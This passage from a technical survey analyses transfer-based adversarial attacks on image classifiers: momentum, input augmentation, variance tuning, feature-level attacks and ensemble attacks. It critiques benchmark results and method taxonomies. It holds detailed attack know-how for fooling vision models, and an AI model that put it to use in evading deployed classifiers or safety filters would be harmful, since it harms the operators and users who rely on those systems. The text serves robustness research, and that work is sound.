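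An analogy with training also supports the split. In *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, Wang and He (2021) treat the image as what is being trained, like a network's weights, and the substitute model as the training data. Transfer to a new model then corresponds to generalisation to new data. Momentum improves the training procedure, while resizing the input in effect adds data, because it is like attacking an additional model that resizes its input first.

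But a method's category can depend on how it is implemented. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (Wan, Deng and Wang, 2025) puts DI and SI with input variations, but puts TI with the methods that manipulate losses or gradients, because TI blurs the gradient with a kernel. The kernel is a shortcut for shifting the image, and TI without it would count as an input variation. Li and colleagues implement TI that way, shifting the image at random by up to 3 pixels in each direction, the same range as the usual 7 by 7 kernel, because they found this more effective.

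### Variance tuning, the main hard case

Variance tuning (VT), which Wang and He introduced, corrects each gradient using gradients measured at noisy copies of the image. They define the "gradient variance" of an image as

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L(f'(x + r_i), y) - \nabla L(f'(x), y)$$

$V$ is the average gradient at $N = 20$ noisy copies of the image minus the gradient at the image itself, so it isn't a variance in the statistical sense. The noise $r_i$ changes each colour value by up to 1.5 times the budget, or 24 levels when the budget is 16. VT adds the value of $V$ from the previous step to the current gradient before updating the momentum. With Inception v3 as the substitute, this raised MI's success rate on Inception v4 from 43.6% to 71.7%.

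Writing out the corrected gradient shows what VT does:

$$\nabla L(x_t) + V(x_{t-1}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L(x_{t-1} + r_i) + \left[\nabla L(x_t) - \nabla L(x_{t-1})\right]$$

The first term is the average gradient over noisy copies of the previous image. The bracketed term is the change in gradient from the previous image to the current one. If VT used $V(x_t)$ instead, the gradient at the current image would cancel, leaving only the average over its noisy copies. The 2026 benchmark's formula for VT uses $V(x_t)$, so taken literally it describes plain noise augmentation with 20 copies.

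Wang and He call VT an optimiser because, in their analogy, the image corresponds to the weights, so sampling near the image is like exploring nearby weights rather than adding data. They took the idea from variance-reduction methods for training, but use it to improve transfer, not to speed up convergence.

The analogy can't settle the matter, because noise fits both descriptions. Evaluating the substitute at $x + r$ is the same calculation as evaluating, at $x$, a model that first adds $r$ to its input, and the gradients are identical because adding a constant doesn't change the derivative. Resizing is different because the gradient has to pass back through it. But a definition that counts every shifted image as augmentation would also include NI, which computes its gradient at $x_t + \alpha\mu g_t$. NI's shift follows past gradients, whereas VT's is random, so a classification could count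 only random shifts as augmentation, which would include VT and exclude NI.

Zhao and colleagues do class VT as an input augmentation, unlike both TA-Bench and the 2026 benchmark. Similar problems arise with other methods:

- EMI ("enhanced momentum"), which Wang, Lin and colleagues proposed together with pre-gradient PI, averages gradients at 11 points along the previous gradient's direction. It raised success on Inception v4 from PI's 60.2% to 72.7%, with 11 gradient passes per step instead of one.
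- The method of Han and colleagues mainly changes the optimiser by replacing the sign function. For gradient entries of 0.8 and 0.00000001, the sign function gives equal steps of 1 and 1, while their rescaling gives 1.46 and 0.54. But it also averages gradients at noisy copies, each drawn around the one before.
- TAIG uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference image, such as a black one, to the real image. Wang and colleagues class it as a change of objective, yet they put MIG, which also uses integrated gradients, with the momentum methods.

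### TA-Bench's matched test

Li and colleagues tested whether the stated innovations of VT, TAIG and IR explain their success. IR penalises interactions between parts of the perturbation, and uses copies with random patches of the perturbation removed. All three make many passes through the network per step, so comparing them with a single-pass attack would be unfair.

For each method, they built a plain baseline with the same kind of augmentation and the same number of gradient passes per step. VT's baseline averages gradients over noisy copies, IR's averages over copies with dropped patches, and TAIG's combines scaling and noise. The baselines leave out the components the methods are named after: VT's correction, IR's penalty and TAIG's integrated gradients.

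Averaged over the ten substitutes, all three baselines reduced victim accuracy more than the methods they imitate. The result was the same when Li and colleagues limited the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm instead of the change to each value. They concluded that augmentation and averaging may be the most effective parts of these attacks.

The algebra above suggests why the baseline might outperform VT. VT relies on an average measured around the previous image and updates it with the difference between two single gradients, which are noisier than an average. The baseline measures its average around the current image. The noise ranges may also differ, since TA-Bench's noise augmentation goes up to the budget and VT's default goes up to 1.5 times the budget. If the baseline used the smaller range, part of its advantage could come from the strength of the noise, but there would still be no evidence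 that VT's correction helps.

The test also leaves open whether PGN and MEF, which appeared too late for it or at about the same time, would beat a matching baseline. Both average gradients over random neighbours, so the baseline should be plain averaging over equally distant points, with the same number of gradient passes. PGN needs two gradients per sampled point, so if it samples 20 points, its baseline should average over 40. The comparison between PGN and GNP gives some reason to expect such a baseline to do well.

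### Zhao and colleagues' test with equal copies

Zhao and colleagues compared VT with other augmentations instead of with a stripped-down version of itself. Papers on SI, VT and Admix had given the new attack several copies of the image per step, but had given DI and TI only one. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of copies for all five attacks. With Inception v3 as the substitute and ResNet-50 as the victim, the success rates were:

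| Attack | Copies per step | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 65.38% |
| VT | 20 | 68.62% |
| DI | 20 | 76.46% |

With the settings that earlier papers used, VT seems to improve on DI by about 3 points, but DI is almost 8 points better when both use the same number of copies. All five attacks improved with more copies, and Zhao and colleagues found that DI, the oldest of them, did best overall.

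They explain the ranking by input diversity, which they measure as how much an augmentation changes the network's raw score for its top class. Over 5,000 images, DI changed this score by an average of 0.23, TI by 0.0017 and SI by 0.00039. VT had the smallest effect, at 0.000091, and Admix lowered the score by 0.035. More diverse inputs should give more transferable perturbations, so DI should come first. Admix should come last because it lowers the score for the correct class, so it doesn't preserve the label well.

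The explanation fits the two ends of the ranking but not the middle. VT has a smaller value than SI and TI, yet in the paper's main results, with ResNet-50 as the substitute, it beats SI on all four undefended victims and beats TI on Inception v3 (67.1% against 63.0%) and ViT (35.9% against 34.5%). The measure is also doubtful, because an augmentation that raised the score for half the images and lowered it equally for the rest would have an average change of zero, however diverse its outputs were. If the size of the change matters, Admix should rank second instead of last. A better test would measure how much the gradients differ between augmented copies of an image.

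The closest thing to a reply is the 2026 benchmark, whose first author, Xiaosen Wang, was also first author of the VT and Admix papers. Wang and colleagues still classify VT as a gradient-based attack and credit its success to more stable updates, without running a matched baseline. But they accept much of the criticism. They list the use of several neighbouring points as a common reason for success, call comparisons between input transformations and gradient-based attacks unfair, and ask researchers to report how much computation the extra copies require.

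Their scores also support Zhao and colleagues' main finding. DI averages 45.6%, below Admix at 53.0%, but DEM, which uses several resized copies, reaches 65.5%. SIA, BSR and L2T score higher still, which suggests that local and learned transformations bring a real gain. The size of that gain is uncertain because the benchmark fixes the budget, step size and number of steps but not the number of copies. BSR, for example, uses 20 copies in Wan and colleagues' experiments.

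### TA-Bench's search for the best combination

Li and colleagues also tested the two groups in combination. They treated the augmentations inside VT and IR as separate options, alongside DI, TI, SI and Admix. UN (uniform noise) adds random noise, up to the budget, to each colour value, and DP (dropped patches) divides the perturbation into patches and removes a random half of them. They combined the augmentations with MI, NI, pre-gradient PI or no momentum, and started from either the clean image (I-FGSM) or a randomly altered one (PGD). Every combination used one augmented copy per step, so none needed more gradient passes than I-FGSM.

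The best combination was UN-DP-DI²-TI-PI-FGSM, where DI² is another name for DI. It lowered average victim accuracy to 42.42%, compared with 91.58% for I-FGSM alone. Li and colleagues then used this stronger back-end to retest the gradient-computation and substitute-training methods.

Adding more augmentations usually helped, but adding SI raised victim accuracy to about 43% and adding Admix raised it to 44.11%. SI alone does help, lowering accuracy from 91.58% to 88.26%. Li and colleagues suggest that scaling or mixing on top of dropped patches distorts the image so much that it no longer resembles the training data. They used each method's default settings, so gentler versions might still help.

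The average also hides large differences between substitutes. Lower accuracy again means a stronger attack.

| Substitute | Best combination | With SI added |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.70% | 42.92% |
| ViT-B | 32.74% | 36.74% |
| DeiT-B | 36.58% | 39.57% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 33.64% | 32.47% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 46.60% | 44.30% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 52.98% | 44.00% |

SI weakens the attack on seven of the ten substitutes but strengthens it on the other three, including by 9 points on EfficientNetV2-M. If excessive distortion causes the weakening, some networks must tolerate much more distortion than others. An attacker who has only one substitute would do better to test SI on it than to rely on the average.

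With the four augmentations in place, the choice of optimiser made almost no difference. Average victim accuracy was 42.42% for PI, 42.45% for NI and 42.46% for MI. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, removing momentum also changed little. The four augmentations alone lowered accuracy from 92.31% to 56.09%, and adding PI lowered it to 55.61%.

Augmentations can be stacked, whereas the optimisers MI, NI and PI are alternatives, and Li and colleagues never ran two of them together. That is a good reason to compare methods within each group, even if both groups belong to the back-end.

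A boundary that served this purpose would separate choosing where to measure gradients from deciding how to combine them over time. VT, EMI, PGN and MEF would then mostly count as augmentations, and momentum and the rescaling by Han and colleagues as optimisers. NI and PI would still be hard to classify because they do some of both, but they use a single gradient per step, so they gain nothing from extra copies. The change would mainly affect flat-region attacks, which would have to beat DI with the same number of gradient passes.

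## Feature attacks: changing what the loss measures

Momentum and input augmentation leave the loss as it is, a measure of error at the substitute's output. A feature attack computes the loss on a middle layer instead. An image's features are the values that this layer produces for it. TA-Bench files these attacks under gradient computation, but Zhao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, make them a category of their own, "feature disruption", with the general formula

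$$g_t = \nabla_x\, d\left(f'_l(x_t),\, f'_l(x)\right)$$

Here $f'_l(x)$ denotes the clean image's features at layer $l$ of the substitute, and $d$ measures how far the altered image's features are from them. The attack follows this gradient to increase the distance.

The argument for doing this has three premises:

1. The last layers are specific to each model, so an attack on the output overfits.
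2. The middle layers of different networks compute similar features.
3. Disturbing those features leads to a wrong prediction, on the victim as well as the substitute.

### TAP, ILA and AA

TAP (transferable adversarial perturbations) keeps the output loss and adds two terms:

$$L(f'(x_t), y) + \lambda \sum_l d\left(f'_l(x_t), f'_l(x)\right) + \eta\, S(x_t - x)$$

The sum covers all layers. $S$ rewards smooth perturbations by averaging the changes to neighbouring pixels and adding up the sizes of the averages. For example, neighbouring changes of 16, 16 and 16 average 16, while changes of 16, −16 and 16 average about 5.

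ILA (intermediate level attack), from *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019), improves an adversarial image that another attack has already made. It first records how that image, $x'$, moved the features of one layer. It then looks for a new image that moves them further in the same direction, by maximising

$$\left(f'_l(x_t) - f'_l(x)\right) \cdot \left(f'_l(x') - f'_l(x)\right)$$

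If the first attack moved two features by 3 and 1, a new displacement of (5, 0) scores 15 and one of (0, 5) scores 5. The first attack used the output loss, so the direction of its displacement carries some information about which changes cause errors.

The activation attack (AA) is a targeted attack. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) describes it as driving the image's features at a chosen layer towards those of an image from the target class.

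### FIA: weighting the features

A plain distance loss treats all features alike. It rewards changes to features that hardly affect the prediction, and it rewards strengthening a feature of the correct class as much as weakening it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, therefore gave each feature a weight. Their attack, FIA, has three stages:

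1. Make $N = 30$ copies of the clean image and black out a random 30% of the pixels in each.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the true class's score with respect to the features of the chosen layer. Add up the 30 gradients and scale the result to length 1. This gives the weights $\Delta$.
3. Run MI-FGSM for ten steps to minimise the weighted sum of the altered image's features, $\sum_j \Delta_j\, f'_{l,j}(x_t)$.

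Suppose the layer has three features and the attacker makes three copies of a cat photograph. Feature A responds to ears, B to a background detail, and C to a pattern more typical of dogs.

| Feature | Gradients on the three copies | Sum | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | 4, −3, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −3, −2, −3 | −8 | −0.8 |

Taken as a vector, the sums have length 10, so dividing them by 10 gives the weights. To minimise the weighted sum, the attack lowers A, raises C and ignores B. If the feature values change from (5, 4, 1) to (4, 4, 2), the weighted sum falls from 2.2 to 0.8. Using the gradients from a single copy could have been misleading, because B has the largest gradient on the first copy. Wang, Guo and colleagues expect averaging to preserve gradients tied to the object and cancel out those specific to one model.

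In tests, the averaged weights did much better than weights from the clean image alone or an unweighted distance. Heavier masking doesn't help, because blacking out half the pixels destroys too much of the image's structure.

FIA computes the weights only once, before the first step, so using 30 copies adds 30 gradient computations per image, whereas VT's 20 copies add 20 at every step.

### NAA: almost the same loss with other weights

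Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, object that saturation can make gradients near the clean image misleading. Suppose a class score rises with a feature's value until both reach 1, and the score then stays at 1 however large the feature gets. If the feature's value is 5, the gradient is zero, although the whole score depends on that feature.

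Like TAIG, their attack, NAA, averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. If the feature rises steadily from 0 to 5 along this path, its gradient is 1 for the first fifth and 0 afterwards, so the average is 0.2. Multiplying by the total change of 5 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full score. In general,

$$A_j \approx (y_j - y'_j) \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}(x_m)$$

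where $y_j$ is the feature's value on the image, $y'_j$ its value on the black image, $F$ the network's output and $x_m$ one of $n = 30$ points on the path. This shortcut assumes that the gradients in the layers before and after $y$ are uncorrelated along the path. Without it, each point would need nearly a million gradient computations.

NAA then minimises the sum of the attributions. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also tried different emphasis for positive and negative attributions, or for large and small ones, but equal treatment worked best. With equal treatment, NAA is closer to FIA than its derivation suggests. The values $y'_j$ are constants and don't affect the gradient, so the gradient is that of FIA's weighted sum with different weights. The points between a black image and the real one are darker copies of the image, as in SI. The main difference is therefore that NAA averages over darker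 copies, while FIA averages over masked ones.

With Inception v3 as the substitute, NAA fooled Inception v4 85.0% of the time, compared with 83.2% for FIA and 41.1% for MI. On an adversarially trained Inception v3, the rates were 50.5%, 36.1% and 16.0%. Wang, Guo and colleagues had reported 43.9% for FIA on that kind of model, using lighter masks that black out 10% of the pixels. NAA's advantage there may therefore be partly due to the settings.

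### Testing the argument

Zhao and colleagues compared five feature attacks on ResNet-50, with 50 steps and a budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates. PGD is their plain iterative baseline. MI ran for 10 steps because more steps can weaken it.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| MI | 85.7% | 78.1% | 55.8% | 31.4% |
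| AA | 61.8% | 64.1% | 43.5% | 26.1% |
| TAP | 77.0% | 77.6% | 50.3% | 28.0% |
| ILA | 94.5% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 38.3% |
| NAA | 96.7% | 95.3% | 85.0% | 55.0% |
| FIA | 97.5% | 97.1% | 88.4% | 61.8% |

They also varied the layer for every attack except TAP, which uses all layers. ResNet-50 has four main stages, conv2_x to conv5_x. The middle stage conv3_x always did best, and the last stage did much worse than the earlier ones. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on Inception v3, where attacks on late layers were the most successful against the substitute but transferred less well than attacks on middle layers.

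This supports the first premise, since an attack that gets better on the substitute and worse elsewhere is overfitting. But the premise holds only to a degree, because all these classifiers learned the same labels and an attack on the output can transfer very well. In the same benchmark, DI, which uses the ordinary output loss, reaches 99.0% on DenseNet-121 and 99.1% on VGG-19, slightly above FIA. FIA does better than DI on victims less like the substitute, where DI reaches only 69.8% on Inception-v3 and 36.9% on ViT.

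The layer tests are weaker evidence for the second premise. The earliest layers detect colours and simple textures that most networks need, so they should be the best to attack if only similarity between networks mattered. The usual explanation for why they aren't the best is that early features have too little influence on the prediction. The argument therefore needs middle features to be both shared between networks and important to the prediction. Measuring how far an attack moves the victim's own middle features would test the sharing more directly. Springer and colleagues made a comparable measurement near the output and found that images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 moved VGG-16's features towards the intended ones much more than they moved ViT's.

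On the third premise, *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) reports that a larger disturbance in the middle layers generally goes with better transfer. But a large disturbance alone doesn't ensure good transfer. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested NRDM, an attack that simply maximises the distance between features. With Inception v3 as the substitute and Inception v4 as the victim, NRDM reached 60.3%, above MI (41.6%) but below FIA (83.5%). With VGG-16 as the substitute and Inception v3 as the victim, it reached 73.6%, below both MI (80.3%) and FIA (95.7%).

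Zhao and colleagues attribute AA's poor result, below PGD on both DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, to its lack of an output loss. That can't be a sufficient explanation, because FIA and NAA also lack an output loss and they lead the table. They do, however, use label information, because they compute their weights from the true class. AA is also at a disadvantage in this test because it is designed to imitate a target image, while the test counts any wrong answer as a success.

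The paper also says that TAP performs well because it includes the output loss, but TAP does worse than PGD on DenseNet-121 and worse than MI on all four victim models. The order of the best attacks also changes with the perturbation budget. At 8/255, NAA overtakes FIA on Inception-v3 (59.9% against 58.4%) and ViT (28.4% against 26.2%).

### BFA, P2FA and the 2026 benchmark

Several later attacks keep FIA's basic loss and are designed to improve its weights. RPA (random patch attack) masks patches of various sizes instead of single pixels. *Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces BFA, which computes the weights from the partly altered images produced during an iterative attack. This is meant to suppress features that matter only to the substitute and strengthen those that other models use. BFA also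 treats features that support the true class separately from those that count against it.

P2FA changes the procedure more. In *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier feature attacks are essentially equivalent to perturbing the features in one step. This is easy to see in FIA, whose weights never change, so every step pushes the features in the same direction, much as FGSM does with pixels. P2FA perturbs the features several times, guided by their importance, and then searches for pixels that produce the perturbed features.

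Wang and colleagues put all of these in a class called "advanced objective function" in their 2026 benchmark. The averages below again leave out the substitute, ResNet-50, but the table includes its column because it helps explain the results.

| Method | ResNet-50 (substitute) | Inception-v3 | ViT | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI alone | 99.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| ILA | 98.7% | 33.4% | 12.8% | 34.5% |
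| FIA | 98.0% | 40.2% | 12.6% | 36.2% |
| NAA | 84.7% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 36.9% |
| RPA | 95.1% | 76.3% | 35.9% | 57.3% |
| ILPD | 97.9% | 72.2% | 44.6% | 59.6% |
| P2FA | 100.0% | 84.0% | 43.7% | 66.8% |
| BFA | 98.4% | 84.8% | 52.7% | 68.9% |

The published averages, which include the substitute, are 38.3% for momentum alone (MI), 38.6% for FIA and 71.6% for BFA. FIA's individual scores average 41.0%, so its published average seems slightly too low. By either figure, FIA is barely better than MI, which contradicts Zhao and colleagues' results.

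### Why FIA's scores disagree

The table compares MI and FIA on Inception v3 in four papers, all with a budget of 16 levels.

| Test | Substitute | FIA steps | MI | FIA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) | ResNet-152 | 10 | 57.2% | 85.3% | 28.1 |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) | ResNet-v2-152 | 10 | 54.1% | 83.0% | 28.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues (2025) | ResNet-50 | 50 | 55.8% | 88.4% | 32.6 |
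| Wang and colleagues (2026) | ResNet-50 | 10 | 37.4% | 40.2% | 2.8 |

The number of steps alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues ran FIA for five times as many steps as the 2026 benchmark did, but the two earliest tests used ten steps, like the benchmark, and still found gains of almost 30 points. Those two tests also used momentum, as the 2026 benchmark does by default, so momentum doesn't explain the difference either.

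The victim models and images explain some of the difference. MI scores 18 points lower in the 2026 benchmark than in Zhao and colleagues' test, although both ran it for ten steps. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, while Zhao and colleagues use 299 by 299 for Inception-v3. This lowers scores overall but doesn't explain why FIA's gain over MI almost disappears.

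The settings specific to feature attacks are more likely to be responsible, especially the layer. Wang and colleagues leave these settings to their published code. In their benchmark, NAA fools its own substitute only 84.7% of the time, whereas in Zhang, Wu and colleagues' test it fooled a ResNet substitute 98.2% of the time, also in ten steps. An attack that often fails on the model whose gradients it uses probably has unsuitable settings. RPA's score also shows that FIA's type of loss can do well under the benchmark's conditions with different weights.

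Someone could settle the question by running FIA in the benchmark's code at each stage of ResNet-50. Until then, BFA's 33-point lead over FIA probably overstates the progress since 2021. BFA may still be a real improvement, since it beats MI by 47 points on Inception-v3, a larger margin than FIA has over MI in any of the four tests.

### Attacks that alter features but keep the output loss

Some attacks change the features of a middle layer while the loss still measures the error at the output. FAUG (feature augmentation), from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation*, adds random noise to the features at each step:

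$$\hat{f}'_l = f'_l(x_t) + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma)$$

FAUG passes the noisy features through the rest of the network, uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and needs only one gradient per step. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, it raised MI's average success on seven other models from 55.6% to 61.6%. The paper also reports a large lead over input augmentations. However, one of these, DI, did slightly worse than MI in that test, though it clearly beats MI in both benchmarks. The input augmentations may therefore have been run at a disadvantage, for example without momentum.

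FAUG and feature losses use different layers. Wang, Yao and colleagues add FAUG's noise to a shallow layer because noise in the middle layers harmed the substitute's accuracy most. Clean feature mixup, a targeted method, is similar but mixes in features from other clean images instead of noise. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2022) adds purposeful perturbations to the features to simulate a model that is harder to fool.

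ILPD (intermediate-level perturbation decay) comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*. They point out that ILA's final image inevitably strays from the direction it set out to follow, and that this can weaken the attack. ILPD replaces ILA's two stages with one. It mixes the altered image's features with the clean ones before passing them on:

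$$z = f'_l(x) + \gamma\left(f'_l(x_t) - f'_l(x)\right), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

If a feature rises from 2 to 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the later layers receive 2.3. Because of this reduction, the attack has to move the features a long way in a harmful direction to cause an error at the output.

If the category requires a loss on the features, neither FAUG nor ILPD belongs in it. Wang and colleagues nevertheless list ILPD under "advanced objective function", although its objective is the ordinary one. But the distinction is less sharp than it looks. By the chain rule, the image gradient of any loss computed at or after layer $l$ is

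$$g_t = J_l(x_t)^\top w$$

where $J_l$ records how each feature responds to each pixel, and $w$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. Apart from TAP, which uses many layers at once, all the attacks in this section have this form and differ in $w$.

| Attack | What $w$ is | When the attack computes it |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | gradient of the output loss at the current features | every step |
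| Plain distance | displacement from the clean features | every step |
| ILA | displacement caused by an earlier attack | once |
| FIA | average gradient over masked clean images, sign reversed | once |
| NAA | average gradient over darker clean images, sign reversed | once |
| FAUG | gradient of the output loss at noisy features | every step |
| ILPD | gradient of the output loss at partly clean features | every step |

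An attacker could therefore run FIA without defining a feature loss, by starting the backward pass at layer $l$ with FIA's weights in place of the usual gradient. This would change the backward pass, as LinBP does, so TA-Bench's classification is reasonable. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) likewise lists TAP, AA, FIA and NAA with SGM and LinBP under "model component", although it has a separate class for loss objectives.

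FIA could also be classed as an input augmentation, because it gets its weights by averaging gradients over masked images. Its own ablation suggests that this averaging is responsible for much of its success. Some evidence indicates that the benefits of feature attacks and augmentations overlap. Zhang, Wu and colleagues added DI and patch-wise PI to both MI and NAA, with Inception v3 as the substitute. On Inception v4, NAA's lead over MI shrank from 44 points to 19, though NAA had less room to improve. But on the adversarially trained Inception v3, where neither attack was near 100%, the lead stayed at about 34 points.

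Separating the two effects would require comparing FIA with an attack that averages the gradients of the ordinary output loss over copies of the input masked in the same way. The baseline should use the same total number of gradient computations as FIA, about 40 for a ten-step attack, which allows only four copies per step.

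## Model integration: attacking several models at once

In model integration, better known as an ensemble attack, an attacker who has several networks averages gradients over them, rather than over masked copies of an image as in FIA. The method is based on the assumption that an image that fools several models at once is more likely to fool another.

Using several substitute models can greatly increase an attack's success rate. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM's average success rate against four transformers and five defences rises from 27.7% with ResNet-50 as the only substitute to 52.2% with four convolutional networks as substitutes.

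### Three ways to average

The attacker has to merge $K$ models into one loss. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the models give to each class. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* later proposed averaging either the logits, which are the raw class scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities, or the losses. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, set out the three rules side by side:

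$$J_{prob} = -\log \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y), \qquad J_{logit} = -\log \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, l_k\Big)_y, \qquad J_{loss} = \sum_k w_k J_k$$

Here $p_k(y)$ is model $k$'s probability for the true class, $l_k$ its logits and $J_k$ its loss. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and are normally equal.

Suppose two models must choose between "cat" and "dog" for a photograph of a cat. Model A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and model B gives it 0.5. The margin, which is the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog", is then 2.2 in A and 0 in B. Raising the first pixel by one unit lowers A's margin by 4, and raising the second by one unit lowers it by 2. Either change raises B's margin by 1. In the table, a model's weight is the rate at which the combined loss rises as that model's margin falls.

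| Average of | Weight of A | Weight of B | Gradient, pixel 1 | Gradient, pixel 2 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.064 | 0.179 | 0.079 | −0.050 | raise the first, lower the second |
| Logits | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 | raise both |
| Losses | 0.050 | 0.250 | −0.050 | −0.150 | lower both |

The three rules give different steps from the same two models, and the steps differ even more once the attack has fooled one model. If B's probability for "cat" falls to 0.01 while A's stays at 0.9, averaging the losses gives B about ten times A's weight, so the step mostly targets a model that is already wrong. Averaging the probabilities gives A about nine times B's weight. Averaging the logits still weights the two equally.

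Xiong and colleagues use logits as their baseline because logits had done better than the other two in earlier tests. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) still uses the rule, testing its attack on pairs of networks with equally weighted logits.

### SVRE: correcting for differences between models

Xiong and colleagues compared the signs of different models' gradients on one image and found very little similarity. They argue that a plain average ignores this variation and can overfit to the particular models in the ensemble. Their attack, SVRE (stochastic variance reduced ensemble), adds an inner loop to every step:

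1. Compute the ensemble's gradient $g^{ens}$ at the current image $x_t$.
2. Starting from a copy of the image, pick one model $k$ at random and compute a corrected gradient at the copy $\tilde{x}_m$:

$$\tilde{g}_m = g^{ens} + \left[\nabla J_k(\tilde{x}_m) - \nabla J_k(x_t)\right]$$

3. Add $\tilde{g}_m$ to an inner momentum, move the copy and repeat, for four times as many inner steps as there are models.
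4. Discard the copy and use the final inner momentum to update the real image.

Suppose the ensemble's gradient for one colour value is 3, and model $k$'s gradient is 6 at the current image and 5 at the copy. Using model $k$ alone would give 5. SVRE adds only model $k$'s change, −1, to the ensemble's 3, which gives 2. Variance tuning has the same structure but uses noisy copies of the image instead of different models.

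With four models, a plain ensemble needs four gradients per step. SVRE needs those four and at least one more for each of its 16 inner steps, so at least 20. A fair baseline would use the same number of gradients with plain averaging, for example by giving each model five augmented copies of the image.

### AdaEA: changing the weights

AdaEA replaces the equal weights with weights that change during the attack. According to Gu and colleagues, it has two parts. The first sets each model's weight according to how much that model contributes to the attack's goal. The second, a "disparity-reduced filter", corrects the gradient where the models conflict. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023), which introduced the method, reports an average improvement of more than 15% over SVRE on CIFAR-10.

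### CWA: flat regions and agreement between models

CWA (common weakness attack) comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Let $p_i$ be the peak of model $i$'s loss nearest to the adversarial image $x$. The loss at $x$ falls short of that peak by roughly half the curvature times the squared distance. With a curvature of 3 and a distance of 2, the shortfall is 6. Halving the curvature reduces it to 3, and halving the distance reduces it to 1.5. For many models and pixels, Chen and colleagues prove that

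$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x-p_i)^\top H_i (x-p_i)\right] \leq \mathbb{E}\left[\|H_i\|_F\right] \, \mathbb{E}\left[\|x-p_i\|_2^2\right]$$

where $H_i$ holds the curvature at the peak. The proof assumes that curvature and distance are uncorrelated. An attack should therefore look for an image in a flat region that is close to every model's peak.

CWA combines two components, one for each goal. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) handles flatness by first moving the image in the direction that weakens the attack, then computing the strengthening step from there. CSE (cosine similarity encourager) handles closeness by taking a small step against each model in turn, each starting where the last one ended, and using the total movement as the update. Chen and colleagues show that, for small steps, this makes the models' gradients more similar. CWA takes about twice as much computation as MI on the same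 ensemble.

The argument that similar gradients bring the peaks closer assumes that the image is already the best one for the ensemble, where the models' gradients cancel out. But with two models, the gradients at that image point in exactly opposite directions, however close the peaks are. The bound still works for dot products, which approach zero as the gradients shrink, but CSE loses the information about gradient size because it rescales every gradient to the same length.

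The experiments also show that CSE depends heavily on the choice of substitutes. Chen and colleagues' main test used four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained models, one of them the transformer XCiT. With this ensemble, CSE beat MI by nearly 30 points on ViT-B/16, and CWA beat MI by 30 points on the strongest defences. The next table shows success rates from their additional test with only the four ResNets.

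| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 90.8% | 81.6% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
| SVRE | 97.3% | 92.2% | 60.5% | 70.4% |
| MI with SAM | 96.7% | 88.1% | 61.9% | 70.8% |
| MI with CSE | 99.1% | 92.4% | 48.8% | 59.5% |
| MI with CWA | 99.4% | 91.3% | 46.6% | 58.2% |

SAM improves the attack on all four victim models. CSE improves it on the convolutional networks but slightly weakens it on the transformers. Chen and colleagues explain that CSE works best when the victim resembles at least one substitute. The four ResNets may also share traits that only ResNets have, in which case more agreement between them would weaken the attack on a transformer.

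Robust models may therefore account for much of CWA's success in the main test. Gu and colleagues describe another attack, LEA2, as an ensemble of standard, weakly robust and robust models.

### What theory says about larger ensembles

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat the substitutes as a sample from a population of models, much as a training set is a sample of data. The victim comes from the same population. Let $L_P(z)$ be the average loss of an adversarial example $z$ over the whole population, and let $z^*$ be the example within the budget that maximises it. The transferability error is the difference:

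$$TE(z) = L_P(z^*) - L_P(z)$$

For squared error, $L_P(z)$ splits into the squared error of the models' average prediction, which Yao and colleagues call "vulnerability", and the variance of the models' predictions, which they call "diversity". They conclude that attackers should choose substitutes that are strong and diverse.

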